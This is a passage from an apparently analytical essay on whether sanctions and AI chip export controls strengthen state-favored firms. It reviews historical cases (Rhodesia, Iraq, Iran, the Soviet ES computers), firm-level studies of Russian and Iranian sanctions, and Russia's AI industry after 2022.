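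In the paper, sanctions rallied people behind the regime most often when they were comprehensive and hit the whole population, the regime made strong claims to legitimacy, and the country had few links to the one imposing the sanctions. China's government makes strong claims about national strength and self-reliance, but the chip controls are far from comprehensive, and China trades heavily with the United States. A country belongs to this group only to the extent that it meets the condition it meets least, so China barely belongs. Its leaders could plausibly still use the controls to justify a national effort in chips, and a Chinese developer that prefers Nvidia's products might have to defend its patriotism, but the paper's 120 episodes don't establish either effect.

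### Rhodesia: the state as buyer and importer

Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, shows most clearly how an embargo can make private business depend on the state. Its white minority government declared independence from Britain in November 1965 to avoid majority rule. Britain imposed sanctions at once, and the United Nations made them comprehensive in 1968.

Tobacco was the country's main export, and many of the white farmers who grew it had feared the break with Britain. Before the embargo, they sold their crop to foreign companies at open auctions. Once those companies could no longer buy openly, the government set up a state corporation to find secret buyers and store what remained unsold. The corporation bought the crop at a guaranteed price and set quotas for how much each farmer could grow, so farmers who had doubted the government's policy now depended on the government to stay in business. Rowe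 (2001), in *Manipulating the market*, calls this the "political capture" of the tobacco industry.

The scarce good in this case was access to a buyer. Imports are a closer parallel to the chip controls. The government held the foreign currency and decided which companies could spend it abroad. Manufacturers with an allocation could sell at home without much foreign competition, and Rowe describes windfalls for business as well as costs. For oil, the government used a single state procurement company, which bought through South Africa. This is similar to an arrangement Krueger describes, in which a government can end the competition for licenses by letting only one firm import.

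Tobacco growers lost income, and many stopped growing the crop. Black workers, who had almost no political voice, also suffered much of the harm. Independent Zimbabwe kept rationing foreign currency by official decision for about a decade after sanctions ended in 1979. Companies that prosper under rationing have a reason to defend it, and so do officials.

White unity in Rhodesia is usually explained as the public rallying behind its leader. Drury (2002), in a review of Rowe's book, noted that scholars widely believed sanctions fail for this reason. The ruling party had already won every seat reserved for mainly white voters in May 1965, six months before the embargo, so sanctions can't have produced its dominance. They can explain why farmers and manufacturers became dependent on the state, which took over their markets only when the embargo closed the old ones. The state's controls alone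 did not keep the economy alive. Hoogvelt and Child (1973) pointed out that Rhodesia's borders with South Africa and Portuguese-ruled Mozambique made a complete blockade unrealistic.

### Iraq: ration cards and oil contracts

Iraq's government controlled both the official supply of scarce goods and much of the smuggling. The United Nations embargoed nearly all trade with Iraq in August 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait. Iraq had imported most of its food, and within weeks the government introduced a monthly ration of flour, rice, sugar and other basics. The rations probably prevented a famine, but they also made almost every household dependent on a state register.

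From late 1996, the UN let Iraq sell oil to pay for food and medicine. The UN held the money, but Iraq chose who bought its oil and who supplied the goods, which let it capture rents. When the official oil price was below the market price, an oil contract was valuable, so Iraq could reward friends with contracts and later demand secret surcharges. Suppliers of food and medicine often inflated their prices and paid part of the difference back to Baghdad.

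A UN inquiry led by Paul Volcker, a former US Federal Reserve chair, reported in 2005 that Saddam Hussein's government had collected about $1.8 billion from these surcharges and kickbacks. The government had earned about $11 billion by selling oil outside the program, largely to neighboring countries. Closer supervision of contracts would therefore not have stopped most of the illicit income.

Inflation destroyed the pay of people on fixed salaries. Some merchants connected to the ruling family grew rich, but their position was insecure. In July 1992 the government executed 42 merchants it accused of profiteering. A company that captures a rent under such a ruler keeps it only as long as the ruler allows.

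Iraq's state was already centralized when the embargo began. The government had nationalized the oil industry in the 1970s. Bombing in 1991 then wrecked power stations and factories that private business needed. The embargo itself extended official control to everyday goods and gave the rulers a new source of income from evasion. Oechslin cites an even harsher view, that Iraq's leaders sometimes seemed to want more suffering in the country.

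### Iran: contracts for the Revolutionary Guards

Iran's new rulers founded the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps in 1979 as a military force separate from the regular army. After the war with Iraq ended in 1988, the government encouraged it to help rebuild the country. Its construction arm, Khatam al-Anbiya, later built dams, roads and pipelines.

Sanctions helped such companies by removing competitors. As Western firms such as Shell and Total pulled back from Iranian gas projects, the government needed domestic contractors with heavy equipment and political backing, and Khatam al-Anbiya had both. Private contractors lost the chance to work with foreign partners, and many struggled to get bank credit. The Guards could also profit from smuggling. In 2011 President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad complained about unofficial docks and referred to "smuggler brothers", which Iranians widely took to mean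 the Guards.

Currency rationing created rents much as import licenses do. In April 2018, as the United States prepared to restore sanctions, Iran's government fixed the price of a dollar at 42,000 rials. By late September, a dollar cost more than three times as much on the open market. Importers allowed to buy dollars at the official rate could make a large profit from the difference alone, which put importers without that permission at a disadvantage. Some of this rent went to well-connected private traders rather than the Guards.

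But the Guards and firms linked to them won large deals before the toughest oil and banking sanctions of 2010 to 2012, so sanctions don't fully explain how the Guards became rich. Ahmadinejad, who had ties to the Guards, took office in 2005. In mid-2006 Khatam al-Anbiya won a contract of about $2 billion, without competitive bidding, for two phases of the South Pars gas field. The UN imposed its first nuclear sanctions on Iran that December, though American sanctions were older. In 2009, as part of a privatization program, a consortium linked to the Guards bought just over half of the state telephone company for about $7.8 billion, after officials excluded a private rival on security grounds.

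Sanctions could also hurt the Guards' companies. In July 2010 Khatam al-Anbiya withdrew from the two South Pars phases it had won in 2006, blaming sanctions. Most likely, domestic politics brought the Guards into business and sanctions later widened their opportunities. We can't determine by how much from national history, but studies of individual Iranian firms are better suited to measuring it.

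### Why chips may be different

The three cases have their own selection problem. Writers return to Rhodesia, Iraq and the Revolutionary Guards because rulers or their allies did so well in those cases. They pay less attention to countries where sanctions made little difference to business or helped a ruler's opponents. Grauvogel and von Soest note, for example, that sanctions encouraged resistance to apartheid in South Africa. So the three cases show that rent capture can happen and how it works, but not how often it happens.

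Countries probably come to face chip controls for different reasons than in the invented example of shaky leaders. The United States singled out China because it had a strong AI industry and a government with large ambitions for it. That government might well have taken more control of AI even without a chip shortage. If we compared China with a country that faces no chip controls and has no comparable ambitions, we would mistake differences that existed before the controls for effects of the controls.

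The breadth of the restriction is just as important. In Rhodesia and Iraq, the state came to control private citizens' access to most foreign trade. A Chinese company that can't get advanced chips can still export clothes, borrow from a bank and buy foreign software. Its government gains leverage over AI developers but not over the whole economy, and a developer's investors can put their money elsewhere.

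A shortage of chips may be harder to escape than an ordinary trade sanction. Portela and Mora-Sanguinetti found that wealth protected countries against economic sanctions but not against suspensions of aid. They attribute this to evasion, since traders will break an embargo for profit but few governments will replace another country's aid. Chips are like other traded goods in that smugglers can profit from them, which helps a rich country such as China. But they are also like aid, because very few companies can make a substitute for the best ones.

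The cases also suggest that officials can capture rents when they control something businesses need. Rhodesian officials allocated the currency manufacturers needed for imports, and Iraqi officials chose the contractors. Beijing had much less of this power while Chinese developers bought chips directly from Nvidia or rented them in Southeast Asia. It gained more in 2026, when it began to admit H200s case by case and developers needed its approval as well as Washington's to get them.

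## Firm-level studies of sanctions in Russia, Iran and Zimbabwe

Economists have measured the effect of sanctions on individual companies by comparing the accounts of sanctioned firms with those of firms that sanctions didn't affect. Most of this work is on Russia, where very large numbers of firms file accounts. The studies disagree about whether firms close to the state did better than other firms. They also cover different kinds of sanctions, and the one most comparable to the chip controls covers Russian companies that lost access to foreign inputs after 2022.

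### Difference-in-differences

Most of these studies use a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose, with invented numbers, that sanctioned firms had average revenue of 100 before sanctions and 80 two years later. Oil prices fell over the same two years, so sanctions may not explain the whole drop. Similar firms without sanctions fell from 100 to 90. The method subtracts their change from that of the sanctioned firms:

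Effect = (80 − 100) − (90 − 100) = −10

This difference is the effect of sanctions only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without them. Nobody can observe that directly, so researchers check whether the two groups changed similarly in the years before the sanctions.

The choice of comparison group can even change the sign of the estimate. If the other firms had fallen to 60, the estimate would be +20, although the sanctioned firms lost as much as before. A study can therefore report that sanctioned firms "gained" when they only shrank less than the comparison firms.

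The estimate also misleads if sanctions affect the comparison group. If the government moved 5 of revenue from each ordinary firm to a sanctioned one, both groups would end at 85 and the estimate would go from −10 to 0, a change of twice the amount moved. This is a problem for measuring how much a sanctioned firm lost, but it matters less for concentration, because market shares depend on firms' relative growth. If sanctioned firms held 40% of an industry and gained 21% relative to the rest, their share would rise to about 45%, whether they had grown or their rivals had shrunk.

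With thousands of firms and several years of accounts, researchers estimate an equation such as

ln(yᵢₜ) = aᵢ + gₛₜ + b × Sᵢₜ + error

Here yᵢₜ is the revenue of firm i in year t, aᵢ captures the firm's permanent characteristics, gₛₜ captures whatever happened to its sector that year, Sᵢₜ is 1 once the firm is under sanctions, and b is the effect of sanctions. Because the outcome is the logarithm of revenue, a b of −0.30 means that revenue falls by 26% (e^(−0.30) − 1 ≈ −0.26).

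### Gains for sanctioned Russian firms

After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the United States put individual Russian companies and businesspeople on sanctions lists. Blocking sanctions banned almost all dealings with them, while milder sectoral sanctions mainly cut companies off from long-term Western loans and some oil technology. Both also covered any firm in which a listed company or person held a majority stake.

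Nigmatulina (2022), in *Sanctions and misallocation. How sanctioned firms won and Russia lost*, followed more than 600,000 Russian firms through these sanctions. Sanctioned firms gained 35% more capital and 21% more revenue relative to other firms. A later version (Nigmatulina, 2023) put the gains at 32% and 20%. It covers 2012 to 2020 and compares each of about 1,100 sanctioned firms with others of similar size in the same narrow industry.

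Nigmatulina's explanation is that the Russian state more than compensated sanctioned firms for the damage. They became 4.7 percentage points more likely to supply the government, and the value of their contracts rose by about 36%. Their short-term loans grew by about 10%. The evidence on subsidies is weaker because the estimate of their value is based on 12 sanctioned firms.

One of Nigmatulina's examples shows how hard it is to attribute these gains to sanctions. The United States sanctioned the businessman Arkady Rotenberg in 2014, and the next year his company won a contract worth 223 billion rubles to build a bridge to Crimea. But Russia needed the bridge because it had annexed Crimea, which was also why the United States imposed the sanctions. Rotenberg might well have won the contract without them. Comparing firms within an industry reduces this problem, but it can't account for the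 Kremlin trusting one builder more than others.

Despite the extra capital, value added, which is revenue minus the cost of bought-in materials and services, rose by only about 9%. In Nigmatulina's example, if one more unit of capital would produce $5 at state-controlled Rosneft and $10 at private Lukoil, moving it from Rosneft to Lukoil would raise the oil industry's output by $5. Protection moved capital in the other direction, toward firms that already had too much, and lowered Russia's productivity by 0.1% to 1%, depending on the model.

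The state owned about 16% of the sanctioned firms, compared with 4% of all firms, so most of the firms it helped were private. The state-owned targets gained more capital than the private ones but no more revenue.

### Losses, except for "strategic" firms

Ahn and Ludema studied the same round of sanctions and found that, on average, a sanctioned company lost about a quarter of its revenue, over half of its assets and about a third of its employees relative to its peers. In the 2019 version of their paper, they reported greater losses in sectors that depended on Western services.

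Sanctioned firms that the Russian government considered strategic did much better than other sanctioned firms, as Ahn and Ludema's shielding model predicts. In a 2017 draft, they identified strategic firms by combining three official lists, which covered firms important for national security, large "backbone" companies and the most important financial institutions. The coefficient for revenue was −0.31 for ordinary sanctioned firms, and being strategic added 0.30, which offset almost all of the loss. The estimated loss of assets was about half for ordinary sanctioned firms and about a third for strategic ones. Strategic firms also avoided the higher risk of closure that other sanctioned firms faced.

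These lists are a weakness in the evidence. Ahn and Ludema used versions from 2015, a year after the first sanctions, so officials may have listed some firms because sanctions had already put them in difficulty. The lists might then partly record which firms the government had already chosen to help, in which case we couldn't use them to predict which firms it would help.

Ahn and Ludema also tested whether state ownership gave firms extra protection. They found no clear effect, but their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large one.

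### Banks that stopped lending to smaller firms

Sanctioned firms could also fare better than other firms without state help. Keerati, in *The Unintended Consequences of Financial Sanctions*, examined 8,596 companies operating in Russia, 650 of them under sanctions, and found that the sanctioned companies' assets shrank by 29% less than those of the others. All had at least $50 million in assets at the end of 2013, so even the study's "small" firms were substantial businesses.

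Before 2014, a few large Russian companies borrowed cheaply abroad while most firms borrowed at home. Sanctions stopped almost all new foreign borrowing by the targeted firms, which then turned to Russian lenders, and interest rates rose. The targeted firms' borrowing costs rose the most, but smaller borrowers got less credit because banks in a risky economy preferred to lend to their largest and safest customers, many of which were sanctioned firms.

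Keerati also considered government support and concluded that it explains only part of the result. The annual reports of large sanctioned banks support the lending explanation, since these banks gave priority to bigger and more resilient borrowers. But the state owned some of the banks, which makes it hard to separate commercial decisions from political ones.

Mamonov, Pestova and Ongena (2023), in *'Crime and Punishment'?*, used data on syndicated loans, which several banks make together, and found that sanctions did real harm only to sanctioned firms that borrowed from sanctioned banks. Sanctioned firms that borrowed from other banks lost sales but increased employment and investment. The average effect across all sanctioned firms could therefore be positive or negative, depending on which banks lent to them.

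### Why the Russian results conflict

The three main studies of the 2014 sanctions differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Accounts used | Firms counted as sanctioned | Comparison firms | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahn and Ludema | 2012–2016, firms in 66 countries | US and EU targets, their subsidiaries and firms linked to a sanctioned person | Same country and sector | Revenue down by about a quarter |
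| Nigmatulina | 2012–2020, Russian firms | US targets and firms they majority-owned | Same industry and similar size | Revenue up by about 20% |
| Keerati | Firms with accounts for 2013–2016 and at least $50 million in assets | US targets and firms they majority-owned | Other firms operating in Russia | Assets shrank by 29% less |

Keerati points out that Ahn and Ludema's comparison group includes foreign companies, which would make sanctioned Russian firms look worse if the foreign companies did better than Russian ones. This can't be the main reason for the conflict, because Ahn and Ludema compare firms within the same country and sector, so a Russian bank is compared with other Russian banks. Foreign firms matter more among the targets, because about a quarter of the sanctioned firms and subsidiaries were based outside Russia, where the Russian government could do less for them.

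Size is a more serious difference. In Ahn and Ludema's data, the average sanctioned firm had about 1,350 employees and the average comparison firm had 48. A recession can affect firms of such different sizes very differently. But Ahn and Ludema still found large losses when they matched each sanctioned firm to a similar one, partly by the value of its assets.

The definition of a sanctioned firm explains more of the conflict between the studies' findings. Ahn and Ludema also counted companies as sanctioned if a sanctioned person was only a director, manager or major shareholder, and these lost the most revenue, about 35%. Firms that governments named directly in blocking sanctions had no clear loss of revenue, assets or staff. The findings still conflict on sectoral sanctions, where Ahn and Ludema found a 27% fall in revenue and Nigmatulina found a rise of about 22%.

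The length of the study probably doesn't explain the different results either. State protection may take years to build up, so Nigmatulina's longer period could have captured more of it. But Keerati chose firms by their accounts for nearly the same years as Ahn and Ludema and still found a relative gain.

The remaining possible explanation for the conflict is the difference in data. Ahn and Ludema's revenue estimate uses about 93,000 annual observations out of almost 400,000 in their sample, because many firms reported no revenue. Nigmatulina's uses about 3.6 million. If sanctioned firms that were doing well were more likely to hide their accounts, the smaller dataset would exaggerate the losses. Nigmatulina's estimate seems the better guide to firms inside Russia, since it uses fuller data and compares firms of similar size throughout. But nobody has run both methods on the same firms, so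 the conflict isn't fully resolved.

The two studies have different findings for the average sanctioned firm, but both support the idea that states shield the firms they want to keep. In both, those firms did better than an ordinary target would have.

### Connected firms in Iran, and rivals in Zimbabwe

None of the main firm-level studies of Iran finds that politically connected firms did better than other firms. *Understanding multi-layered sanctions* (Shamsi 2023) found that connected and unconnected listed firms had equal percentage losses. Unconnected firms lost five dollars in total for every dollar connected firms lost, because the unconnected group was much larger. Equal percentage losses would leave the market as concentrated as before.

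Sanctions on Iran were so broad that Shamsi could not simply sort firms into sanctioned and unsanctioned ones. Shamsi instead measured how much of the text of each company's meetings and reports used phrases typical of writing about sanctions, as described in a column for CEPR, a network of economists based in Europe. Firms that used more of this language lost more stock market value after bad news about sanctions, so the measure reflects some real exposure to them. It could still miss favors to connected firms, since a company that profits from smuggling has little reason to discuss it with shareholders.

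*The Impact of Financial Sanctions* (Ghasseminejad and Jahan-Parvar, 2020) studies companies on the Tehran Stock Exchange from 2011 to 2016. It finds that sanctions did more damage to connected firms than to others, and that connected firms' shares recovered less when sanctions ended.

*On Target?* (Draca, Garred and colleagues, 2022) examines how investors reacted to news about the nuclear talks. It tracks listed companies owned by the Revolutionary Guards or by Setad, a conglomerate under Iran's supreme leader. These holdings made up about 10% of the exchange's value. After a breakthrough in Geneva in November 2013, shares in these companies rose by an estimated 3.8 percentage points over two days, adding about $465 million to the two groups' holdings. Other companies' shares also rose when the talks made progress, but by less.

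Investors thus expected the elite's companies to gain the most from the end of sanctions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that sanctions had enriched them. This also conflicts with the weaker recovery that Ghasseminejad and Jahan-Parvar found. One study examined hopeful news and the other the removal of sanctions, and they may have defined connections differently.

Timing may explain why the findings of Draca and colleagues differ from Shamsi's. Draca and colleagues found that elite-owned firms no longer reacted more strongly than others to news after Donald Trump's election in 2016. In Shamsi's data, companies discussed sanctions most when Trump left the nuclear deal in 2018. Sanctions may have hit connected firms hardest while many countries coordinated them, then hit all firms alike once the United States acted alone and more broadly.

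All three studies use data on listed companies, so they can't settle the argument about the Revolutionary Guards. The docks and construction contracts that made the Guards rich mostly didn't belong to listed companies.

Other evidence from Iran suggests that sanctions do not squeeze out small firms. A summary of survey research by the Economic Research Forum reports that smaller companies tended to withstand sanctions better. Bourse & Bazaar's *Are Sanctions Boosting Corporate Profits in Iran?* notes that sanctions seldom drive companies out of business, and that Iranian firms seem to have protected their margins by raising prices. A small workshop can often change suppliers or products quickly, but a developer of large AI models has less freedom because it needs thousands of chips before it has anything to sell.

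There is much less firm-level evidence from Zimbabwe. The United States and the European Union began sanctioning Zimbabwean individuals and companies in the early 2000s, and unsanctioned companies gained at the expense of sanctioned rivals. Sanctions on a dominant firm can therefore make a market less concentrated, as long as customers can switch and the state doesn't intervene. This is less likely to happen among Chinese developers because the chip controls apply to all of them.

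### Russian importers after 2022

The 2022 sanctions on Russia included export bans that resemble the chip controls. *Trade Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) studies what happened to Russian firms that had relied on the banned goods. Nigmatulina co-wrote it, so the contrast with the 2014 results isn't simply a disagreement between rival researchers.

The researchers recorded which products each of 35 countries banned and when. The bans covered goods worth 36% of Russia's imports before the war, with electronics, machinery and vehicles among the main targets. They then combined Russian customs records with government contracts, rail shipments and the accounts of over two million firms.

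Russia's imports of a banned product from a country that had banned it fell by 55% on average, relative to other imports, and by 72% at the end of 2023. Its imports of the same products from friendlier countries such as China and Turkey more than doubled. Russian customs records list both where goods were made and where they were shipped from, and they show that almost all of this increase was rerouting. About two-thirds of it was goods made in the countries that had imposed bans. Counting all routes, imports of sanctioned products still fell by 27%, so evasion made up for only about half of the loss.

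The researchers counted a firm as exposed if, in the three years before the war, it had imported a product from a country that later banned its export to Russia. About 2.5% of firms met this definition. The researchers compared them with other firms in the same industry and allowed for different trends after 2022 among importers, exporters and firms under targeted sanctions. The revenue of exposed firms fell by about 14% and didn't recover in 2023. In science and technology, it fell by 18% to 20%. Exposed firms were also slightly more likely to stop reporting sales, which may mean more of them closed.

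This time, government contracts did not make up for the losses. Exposed firms became about two percentage points less likely to win a contract in a given year, and the value of the contracts they won fell by 31%. Their incoming domestic rail shipments fell by 16%, so they don't seem to have replaced foreign inputs with Russian ones. The researchers tested only whether contracts shielded firms, so loans and subsidies may have helped some of them, but not enough to prevent the fall in revenue.

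The number of firms helps explain the difference from 2014. The earlier sanctions hit around 1,100 companies that the United States chose largely for their government ties or their place in strategic industries. The export bans hit roughly 50,000 firms because of what they imported. Protecting that many would have cost far more, and few of them had political connections.

Competitors didn't make up for the revenue that affected firms lost. Industries that had depended more on banned imports lost revenue as a whole, and fewer of their firms filed accounts. If anything, fewer new firms entered. Losses also spread through supply chains, with an additional loss of about half the direct effect for a firm whose supplier had lost imports and about a quarter for a firm whose customer had.

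This study is the clearest evidence that denied inputs can reduce the number of firms, but it did not measure market concentration, so it doesn't show that the survivors became more dominant. Only direct importers counted as exposed, and they are usually larger than average, so their losses could even have spread sales more evenly across firms.

The recorded value per kilogram of banned goods did not rise relative to that of other imports. This is puzzling if sanctions create scarcity rents, which should make banned goods more expensive. Egorov and colleagues suggest that Russian firms may have bought cheaper or worse versions. Another possibility is that middlemen added their profit after the goods had crossed the border, so it would not appear in customs records.

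The bans didn't reduce imports of the goods that mattered most to the Russian state, the critical components that Ukrainian military intelligence had identified in Russian weapons. These imports may have risen relative to imports of other goods. However, firms that had worked on military contracts lost about as much as other exposed firms. The state seems to have secured particular parts for its weapons while leaving many of its suppliers short of other goods.

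### Which results could apply to AI chips

The results from the 2014 Russian sanctions lists and from Iranian share prices are the hardest to apply to chip controls. Those sanctions targeted particular owners or a whole economy, and they affected firms by freezing assets, cutting off loans and closing export markets, none of which the chip controls do to an ordinary Chinese developer. The Russian results are more applicable when the United States blacklists an individual Chinese company.

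Keerati's mechanism began with foreign loans, but something similar could happen with chips. A large company that can no longer buy or rent Nvidia chips has to look for Chinese ones. If Chinese chipmakers can't meet the extra demand, prices rise and some buyers go without. A chipmaker may then favor its biggest regular customers over a startup, even without instructions from officials. A chipmaker has less reason to do this than a bank does, though, because a bank needs its borrower to survive for years, while a chipmaker can ask for payment up front.

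The study of Russian importers is more directly relevant because it shows what happens when firms lose an input. Its numbers don't carry over to chip controls, because Russian firms lost thousands of products at once during a war and couldn't rent a missing machine part over the internet, as Chinese developers have rented chips. But even rerouting goods through a willing neighbor on a huge scale did not make up for Russia's losses, so smuggling alone may not fully replace legal chip sales.

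Shielding is harder to judge. Russia did not protect tens of thousands of importers, but China has only dozens of serious AI developers and a much larger budget than Russia, so in this respect its position is closer to Russia's in 2014. China would still have to find chips for the developers it protects, but Russia's success in obtaining weapons parts suggests that a state can secure a scarce input for the uses it cares about most.

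These effects may not last. The Russian data end in 2023, less than two years after the bans began, and firms can learn to do without an input or get a domestic supplier to make it. Egorov and colleagues cite research by Liu, Liu, Makarin and Wen, which found that foreign export controls led affected Chinese firms and their suppliers to innovate more.

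## Case histories of states cut off from computing technology

Company accounts can show what firms lose when sanctions cut off their inputs, but not who keeps building the technology. The closest precedents for answering that second question are countries that lost access to computers or AI chips. The Soviet Union was under a Western computer embargo for four decades, Russia has struggled to buy AI chips since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and Iran was under American sanctions long before modern AI existed.

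### The Soviet Union copies IBM

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) was an American-led alliance that restricted sales of strategic goods to communist countries. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* dates it to 1949 and treats it as a precursor to today's AI chip rules because CoCom gave particular attention to computing equipment.

The embargo was never complete. By the 1970s European governments wanted to sell computers in the East. To keep Britain in the alliance, the United States let it export its slower computers but not its faster ones, Cain writes in *Computers and the Cold War*. Soviet buyers and Western businesspeople also formed dummy companies that bought computers legally and then smuggled them into Russia, according to Inventing Europe's *Circumventing restrictions*.

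Soviet engineers built a variety of their own computers during the embargo's first two decades. Sergei Lebedev's institute in Moscow designed fast machines for scientists, Bashir Rameev's team in Penza designed the Ural family, and a factory in Minsk made cheaper computers named after the city. But programs written for one design usually wouldn't run on another. Even the Ural models were only partly compatible with each other, and the largest performed about 100,000 operations per second, according to the Russian Virtual Computer Museum. In 1964 the American company IBM announced the System/360, a range of computers of different sizes that could all run the same programs.

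In 1966 the Soviet radio ministry ordered its own family of compatible computers, first called Ryad ("row") and later the Unified System, or ES. According to the Russian Virtual Computer Museum, Lebedev's institute led the project at first, and any other organization could join as a co-producer. But the ministry chose to copy IBM's System/360 over the objections of Lebedev and other leading designers, some of whom wanted to work with the British company ICL instead.

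It isn't clear when Soviet officials chose IBM's design. The official history gives December 1969. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, wrote that a senior member of the Soviet Academy of Sciences had leaked the decision about ten years earlier, which would be around 1964. The CIA thought that work on some models must have begun before 1969. If the leak was accurate, officials may have made the choice before they asked their own engineers for a plan.

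Copying IBM's machines was supposed to save time and money and let Soviet users run the programs already written for them. At first it didn't save time, and in the early 1970s the CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* estimated that the project was at least three years behind schedule. Factories across the Soviet bloc eventually made more than 15,000 ES computers.

Most of the rival civilian designs disappeared. The Ural and Minsk families ended in the 1970s. Lebedev's institute lost the leadership of the ES project but kept designing its own machines for scientists and the military, including the Elbrus series, so the country was never left with a single design.

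The ES series did not have a single decision-maker either. Malinovsky's *Pioneers of Soviet Computing* describes political and bureaucratic intrigue around it. One quarrel started when Polish engineers built the ES-1032, a better version of one of the series' computers, with the processor, memory and data channels in one cabinet. The State Planning Commission, the state science committee, the military-industrial authorities and the radio ministry argued fiercely about it. The Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family* attributes the difference to component quality, since the architecture was the same everywhere.

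Components were still the series' weak point in the 1980s. A lack of microelectronic parts stopped most work on three planned models, and the series fell further behind IBM, according to the Russian Virtual Computer Museum. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that by early 1985, just after Washington had relaxed its export rules, Soviet buyers were talking about ordering thousands of ordinary American personal computers.

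Cappiello (2010) argues in *Minding the Gap* that changes in Western export controls during the 1960s led to corresponding changes in Soviet technology policy. The embargo also helps explain why the Soviet Union copied IBM's computers, which other countries could buy.

But the timing is evidence against blaming the embargo for the loss of variety. CoCom had been restricting trade for about fifteen years when the System/360 appeared, and rival Soviet designs had multiplied in that time. Countries that could trade freely with the United States also moved toward IBM's standard. In Japan, for example, Fujitsu and Hitachi built IBM-compatible machines. Customers everywhere wanted programs that ran on more than one computer, so Soviet planners would probably have cut the number of designs even without an embargo. Free trade might have cut it further, because imports could have replaced several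 of the Soviet machines.

The Soviet case can't show a state pushing private firms aside, because the Soviet Union had no private computer firms. Rameev's team and Lebedev's institute both worked for the state before and after the decision to copy IBM. The country did lose variety in its computer designs.

### Russia since 2022

Russia had large private technology companies when the United States and its allies cut off its access to most advanced semiconductors, soon after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Washington extended its AI chip thresholds to Russia more than a year later.

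Russia allows "parallel import", in which traders bring in goods without the maker's permission, and AI chips kept arriving this way, at least for a while. CNews' *Российский бизнес ищет новые каналы поставок GPU-серверов* (2026) cites estimates from Kodik, a Russian AI company, that these traders delivered thousands of servers with AI chips in 2024 but only tens in 2026, and that delivery time rose from two months to six. Training servers usually hold eight chips each, so even 99 servers would hold fewer than 800 chips.

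Tighter enforcement is the obvious explanation for the fall, but growing demand for AI hardware is another. In CNews' *«Гигант — Компьютерные системы»: GPU-серверы становятся дефицитом из-за спроса на ИИ* (2026), a Russian server supplier says that demand for AI infrastructure has begun to outrun the supply of GPU servers. Smugglers in Moscow have to compete for this hardware with AI companies all over the world.

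The companies that train Russian models were among the largest owners of computing power before the war. In November 2021 Russia had seven machines on the Top500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers. Yandex, a search and technology company, owned three, the bank Sberbank two and the telecom company MTS one. Russia's training supercomputers still date from before the invasion, according to AsiaOne's *Kazakhstan boosts AI co-operation with Russia* (2026).

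In 2026 the same three companies and T-Bank, an online bank, lead the development of Russian models. *Russia's AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability* (Kuteynikov and Popovets, 2026) points out that none of the four is a startup and that all depend on state licenses, contracts and goodwill. The four companies use a mix of Chinese chips, Western chips bought before the controls, and smuggled chips. Sberbank says it trains its GigaChat model from scratch, using an architecture modeled on that of China's DeepSeek. T-Bank and MTS build on Qwen, the open-weight models from China's Alibaba, and Yandex used Qwen to make YandexGPT 5 Pro.

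Sberbank is in the strongest position. The state controls it, and it expects to earn about 500 billion rubles from AI in 2026, according to Независимая газета's *Сбер на искусственном интеллекте в этом году заработает около 500 миллиардов рублей* (2026). But money and state backing have not solved its chip problem. AsiaOne reports that its chief executive, German Gref, went to China in May 2026 to discuss buying the most advanced Chinese chips. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that they were inconclusive. This fits Ahn and Ludema's model, in which a government can shield a favored firm enough to keep it in business but can't restore the inputs it has lost.

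Gref said in September 2026 that Russian models were about six months behind Chinese ones. According to Говорит Москва's *Герман Греф заявил об отставании российских нейросетей от китайских моделей ИИ*, he argued that the winners in AI are those who can run many experiments at once, which takes a lot of computing power. BFM.ru's *«Сбер» и «Яндекс» признали отставание российской ИИ-отрасли от Китая и США* (2026) reports that Alexander Krainov, Yandex's head of AI development, agreed with Gref that conditions for Russian AI were very difficult. Sber and Yandex have a reason to stress the shortage, since both would benefit if the government gave them more computing power, but their dependence on Chinese models suggests that the shortage is real.

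#### The sale of Yandex

Yandex was Russia's largest private technology company until 2024, when its Dutch-registered parent sold the Russian business for about 475 billion rubles, or $5 billion. The government had to approve the buyers, who included the company's managers and a fund owned by the oil company Lukoil. Russian rules also forced sellers from countries the government called "unfriendly" to accept a steep discount.

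The war explains this sale much better than the chip controls. It had left Yandex with a Western stock listing, a founder under European sanctions and a Russian government that wanted control over what Russians read online. Yandex's parent company kept a few foreign businesses and became Nebius, which now runs AI data centers full of Nvidia chips. Access to those chips probably gave the businesses that left more reason to cut all ties with Russia, but it doesn't explain the government's role in choosing who bought the rest.

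Other companies changed hands for reasons unrelated to chips. T-Bank's founder, Oleg Tinkov, sold his stake in 2022 after condemning the war, and said the Kremlin had forced him to. In December 2021, before the invasion, companies linked to the state gas producer Gazprom took control of VK, which owns Russia's largest social network.

#### Permits, reserved capacity and small developers

State control has continued to grow since then. A law that took effect in September 2026 covers "large foundation models", which it defines as those with at least one billion parameters, so it includes some quite small models. Kuteynikov and Popovets explain that the law offers state support, and potentially protected markets, to developers that meet requirements on Russian ownership, local data storage and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". Under a draft scheme, laboratories would test each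 model and the digital ministry would decide whether it qualifies. Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling* (2026) argues that the law puts domestic models under state control.

Putin's decree of November 2, 2026 requires private data centers in Russia to set aside a tenth of their free room and computing capacity in case the state needs it. It also lets a government commission authorize the use of data centers abroad if the Federal Security Service (FSB) agrees. The decree makes AI developers more dependent on officials, but American chip rules are probably not the main reason for it. According to Meduza's *Putin orders private data centers in Russia to reserve 10%* (2026), Ukrainian drones had hit data centers belonging to Yandex, Sberbank and VK the month before, which explains the decree better.

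The power to approve foreign data centers could still matter a lot for AI. In October 2026 Freedom Holding, a Kazakh financial group, said it was ordering up to 300 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. If Kodik's estimate is right, that would be more than Russia now gets from parallel importers in a year. A Russian developer that wanted to rent some of these servers would need permission from Russia's security services, and the new American rule on remote access could also restrict large rentals.

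Russian state bodies may soon seek the same chips as private developers. In October 2026 a government working group proposed allowing foreign graphics processors in state systems and critical infrastructure because Russia makes none of its own, according to CNews' *Иностранные графические процессоры допустят к работе на критической инфраструктуре и госсистемах России* (2026).

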